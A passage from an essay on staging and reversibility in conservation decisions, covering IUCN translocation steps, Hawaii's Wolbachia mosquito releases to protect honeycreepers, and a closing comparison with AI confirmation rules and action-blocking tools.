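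Chapman and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could help, because an algorithm can practice millions of decisions in many different simulated ecosystems without settling on one best model. It could also learn from historical records, as researchers have done with hospital data on sepsis treatments. But Chapman and colleagues warn that few ecosystems have records as full as a hospital's, and that it is hard to judge from old data how an untried strategy would perform. Their successful examples come from video games, high-altitude balloons and medicine, so the case for using reinforcement learning in conservation still rests mostly on argument. An algorithm trained this way could suggest which field experiment to run, but only an experiment in the real ecosystem can reveal a harm that every simulator leaves out.

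### The steps in IUCN's guidelines

IUCN's 2013 guidelines for moving species recommend the same caution when releasing animals. The table shows how the guidelines' main steps would work for the bird and the snail.

| Step | What managers do | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Check the habitat, the law, local opinion and whether the source population can spare animals | Find out whether the refuge has enough food for the bird |
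| Risk assessment | Estimate the danger to the source population and to species at the destination, including from disease | Survey the snails and study the bird's diet |
| Trial release | Start with a few animals if important questions remain | Release a few birds with radio tags |
| Monitoring | Track the released animals and the ecosystem around them | Count snails as well as birds |
| Exit plan | Decide in advance what result would make them stop or reverse the release | Recapture the birds if snail numbers fall below a set level |

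Managers are most likely to regret leaving out the exit plan. If they wait until after the release to choose the limit that triggers it, people who have spent years on the project will be deciding whether it has failed. A planning tool also has to score the release and the exit plan together, which a stepwise penalty doesn't do.

The guidelines are stricter about releases outside a species' historical range. If managers can't reliably show that the risk is low, IUCN advises them to look for an alternative instead. This puts the burden of proof, the main point of contention in the dispute over managed relocation, back on the people who want to move the bird. The advice is sensible if there is an alternative, such as captive breeding, but it gives managers little help if there isn't.

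### Hawaii's mosquito releases

Managers in Hawaii are using a reversible tool to prevent an irreversible loss. Honeycreepers are small forest birds found only on these islands. *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026) reports that 17 species remain of the 50 to 60 that once existed. Introduced mosquitoes infect the birds with avian malaria. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service estimates that a single infected bite has a 90 percent chance of killing an ʻiʻiwi, one of the honeycreeper species. The surviving species live mainly in high forests that used to be too cold for mosquitoes but are warming.

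The tool is the *incompatible insect technique*. Technicians drop male mosquitoes, which don't bite, from helicopters. The males carry a strain of the bacterium *Wolbachia* that the wild females lack, so the eggs from these matings don't hatch. Doucette (2026) reports in *Holding the Mosquito Line* that crews on Maui aim for about ten released males for every wild male. If the released males competed for mates as well as wild males do, ten of every eleven matings would fail.

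The released males leave no descendants, so the effect lasts only as long as the releases do. Once the releases stop, the remaining wild mosquitoes breed normally, and fertile ones also fly in from untreated forest. Doucette therefore concludes that the releases must continue indefinitely. Because the effect is temporary, the technique is easy to abandon if it does harm, but a budget cut or a missed shipment can also end the protection. All the males come from a facility on the US mainland that ships them weekly. The program has received more than $49 million in federal money, according to Greenaway. Kauaʻi Now's *State races to save Kauaʻi’s endangered forest birds through captive breeding* reports that conservation officials asked Hawaii's legislature for roughly $12 million for forest birds in 2026 and got about $1.6 million.

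A local group, Hawaiʻi Unites, sued to make the state prepare a fuller environmental study. In *Lab-Altered Mosquito Methods*, the group warned that the project might "irreversibly damage" the ecosystem. In *Mass Release of Experimental Mosquitoes to Begin on Kaua‘i This Month*, it listed the accidental release of females among its concerns. If enough females with the new strain survived and bred, their descendants could replace the wild mosquitoes, and ending the releases would not bring the old population back. The released males would also be compatible with the new females, so the technique would stop working. But replacing one population of an introduced mosquito with another would be a much smaller loss than the extinction of a bird.

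The state won in the trial court in February 2024 (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, *Judge rules in favor of mosquito control in East Maui*, 2024) and on appeal in April 2025 (NY1, *Appeals court sides with state on mosquito release*, 2025). The group's founder has since announced that the state Supreme Court ended the case (Lia, *State Supreme Court Ends our Mosquito Case*). Releases on Maui began in November 2023, while the case was under way, and continued during the appeal, so the lawsuit doesn't explain why the program started so late.

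### What the preparation time cost

Greenaway writes that the program took a decade to develop. On Kauaʻi, researchers released about 20,000 male mosquitoes in October 2023 to measure how far they flew and how long they lived. They planned to begin large releases the next year (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, *Pilot study underway on Kauaʻi using mosquito birth control*, 2023). The large releases began in February 2025 and covered 3,000 acres (Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project, 2026), about 5 percent of the area the government had proposed to treat.

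This was too late for one honeycreeper, the ʻakikiki. Hawaiʻi DLNR's project page, *Raise your leo*, cited a forecast that the species would be extinct by 2025. Biologists found only two in the wild that year and last saw one on August 29.

| Species on Kauaʻi | Earlier estimate | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ʻAkikiki | Fewer than 10 breeding females in 2024 | None known in the wild, 31 in captivity |
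| ʻAkekeʻe | Fewer than 100 in 2025 | A few |
| ʻAnianiau | About 3,800 in 2023 | Fewer than 500 |
| Kauaʻi ʻamakihi | Thousands in 2023 | Fewer than 500 |

The recent figures come from Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026). The earlier ones come from the recovery project and an interview with its manager in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Native birds suffer dramatic decline on Kauaʻi* (2026).

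An earlier start might not have saved the wild ʻakikiki. In late 2025, mosquito numbers surged across the plateau where crews were already releasing males and spreading a bacterium that kills mosquito larvae. The treatment didn't prevent the surge, although there might have been even more mosquitoes in the treated forest without it. The technique had cut dengue-carrying mosquitoes by 90 percent on two islands in China, according to Scientific American, but it is harder to use in steep forest that crews can reach only by helicopter. Doucette describes small signs of progress on Maui, such as fewer wild females in the traps, but cautions that only several years of data can separate a real decline from the effects of weather.

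To find out whether the birds benefit, the program has to compare treated forest with similar untreated forest. Its scientists published methods for doing so in *A monitoring framework to assess forest bird population response* (2025). This is active adaptive management, but the answer may come slowly because birds that breed slowly may need years to show any improvement. In 2023 the state expected at least two Maui species to die out within two to fifteen years if malaria went unchecked (Hawaiʻi DLNR, 2023).

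The ʻakikiki still exists because managers began breeding it in captivity in 2015, long before the mosquito releases were ready. Managers of the Christmas Island pipistrelle did not try this until it was too late. Captivity also has risks. The captive ʻakikiki flock fell from 41 birds in July 2026 to 31 in September. An unexplained illness was killing honeycreepers at a breeding center on Maui in August, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Bird sanctuary on Maui reports honeycreeper deaths* (2026), but it is unclear whether the illness caused the decline.

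Officials have since turned to a more drastic plan, hoping to capture up to 40 birds on Kauaʻi by October 2026 and release about 20 of them on Hawaiʻi Island, where the forests reach higher elevations and have fewer mosquitoes. Schneck (2026) reports in *Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria* that conservationists were still searching for the last birds in late November.

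A decrease-only penalty with an inaction baseline would have been close to zero for releasing the males, because releasing them rules out almost nothing that managers could otherwise do. As with the pipistrelle, the penalty would also have given nobody a reason to act quickly.

### Where staging fails

Some interventions achieve little unless managers complete them. If rabbits double in number every year, a population cut by 99.9 percent recovers in about ten years. Managers can still stage the preparation, as they did on Macquarie Island by spreading a virus before the second baiting. They can also practice on a smaller island first. But once baiting starts, stopping halfway can be the worst choice, because the poison has already killed other animals and the rabbits will recover.

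A trial also can't reveal harm that appears after it ends. In the earlier example, the bird had a 10 percent chance of being a danger to the snail, and finding out before moving it was worth an extra 0.2. A five-year trial with perfect recapture achieves that full gain only if any harm is certain to show within five years. If there is a one-half chance that the harm would show by then, the gain is 0.1, and five years without trouble lower the risk to the snail only from 10 percent to about 5. For a harm that takes 35 years to appear, as with the smelt in California, the trial would gain nothing and might give managers false confidence.

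Finally, a trial needs animals that the species can survive without. In 2019 managers on Maui moved some kiwikiu, an endangered honeycreeper, to a reserve where people had spent six years restoring the forest. Within weeks the birds became severely ill or disappeared, and examinations of the dead birds confirmed malaria. Managers learned that the reserve had far more mosquitoes than they had expected, but more mosquito trapping beforehand might have shown this without risking any birds. In July 2026 biologists thought that a single wild female ʻakekeʻe might remain, so managers cannot form both a trial group and a group held back in case the trial fails.

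One solution is to practice on a more common species first. In the interviews reported in *Perceived Barriers to the Use of Assisted Colonization for Climate Sensitive Species*, 15 of the 22 participants supported this or were interested in it. One suggested moving ʻamakihi to Lānaʻi, which had lost its own population, to learn techniques before trying them on a species with 80 or 100 birds left. Another said that nobody wanted to pay for practice on common species. Time to practice is also limited, since the ʻamakihi of Kauaʻi fell from thousands to hundreds in about three years.

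### Written rules and human approval

AI companies use a different kind of staging, in which a system stops before a serious step and asks a person. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also suggests that a model waiting for an answer should look for ways to keep working, for example by making reversible choices. Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from 2025 similarly say that its models should limit unauthorized side effects, and should generally avoid irreversible actions or ask for confirmation first.

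Software can also enforce such a rule. *POLAR*, which scores how reversible an agent's next action is, can block an action with a low score, ask the user to confirm it, or merely record it. The paper compares results only for blocking. Blocking raised the average task score in eight of 18 combinations of AI model and task, and mostly helped weaker models. For the strongest model on airline bookings, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores measure whether the agent completed its task, so they show how much blocking hinders the agent better than how much harm it prevents.

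A written rule can make a conservation advisory system check for things its model leaves out, which a penalty can't do. A designer could require the system, before it recommends any release, to list the groups of native species that nobody has surveyed at the destination. The snail's group might then appear on the list even though the snail is in no database, and a manager could send someone to look. A rule can also require an exit plan or specify who has to approve a release. The system might still follow the rule badly, by producing a list so long that nobody reads it.

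A penalty is better than a rule to ask first for comparing plans that all have some permanent effect, because the rule would send every plan to the manager unranked. A planner that searches through thousands of reserve networks can't ask about each one, but it can subtract a penalty from each score. Designers can also test how the advice changes with β, whereas rewording a rule can affect a language model in less predictable ways.

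Rules that require a system to ask before acting are mostly meant for software, where an hour's wait usually does no harm, but a dying species may be lost during a delay. If a bird has a 5 percent chance each month of declining beyond rescue, waiting six months for approval carries a 26 percent chance of losing it. A rule for a conservation adviser should therefore cover delay as well. Whenever the system recommends waiting, it should state what could be permanently lost in the meantime, the date by which someone must decide, and what managers can safely do before then, such as starting a captive flock.
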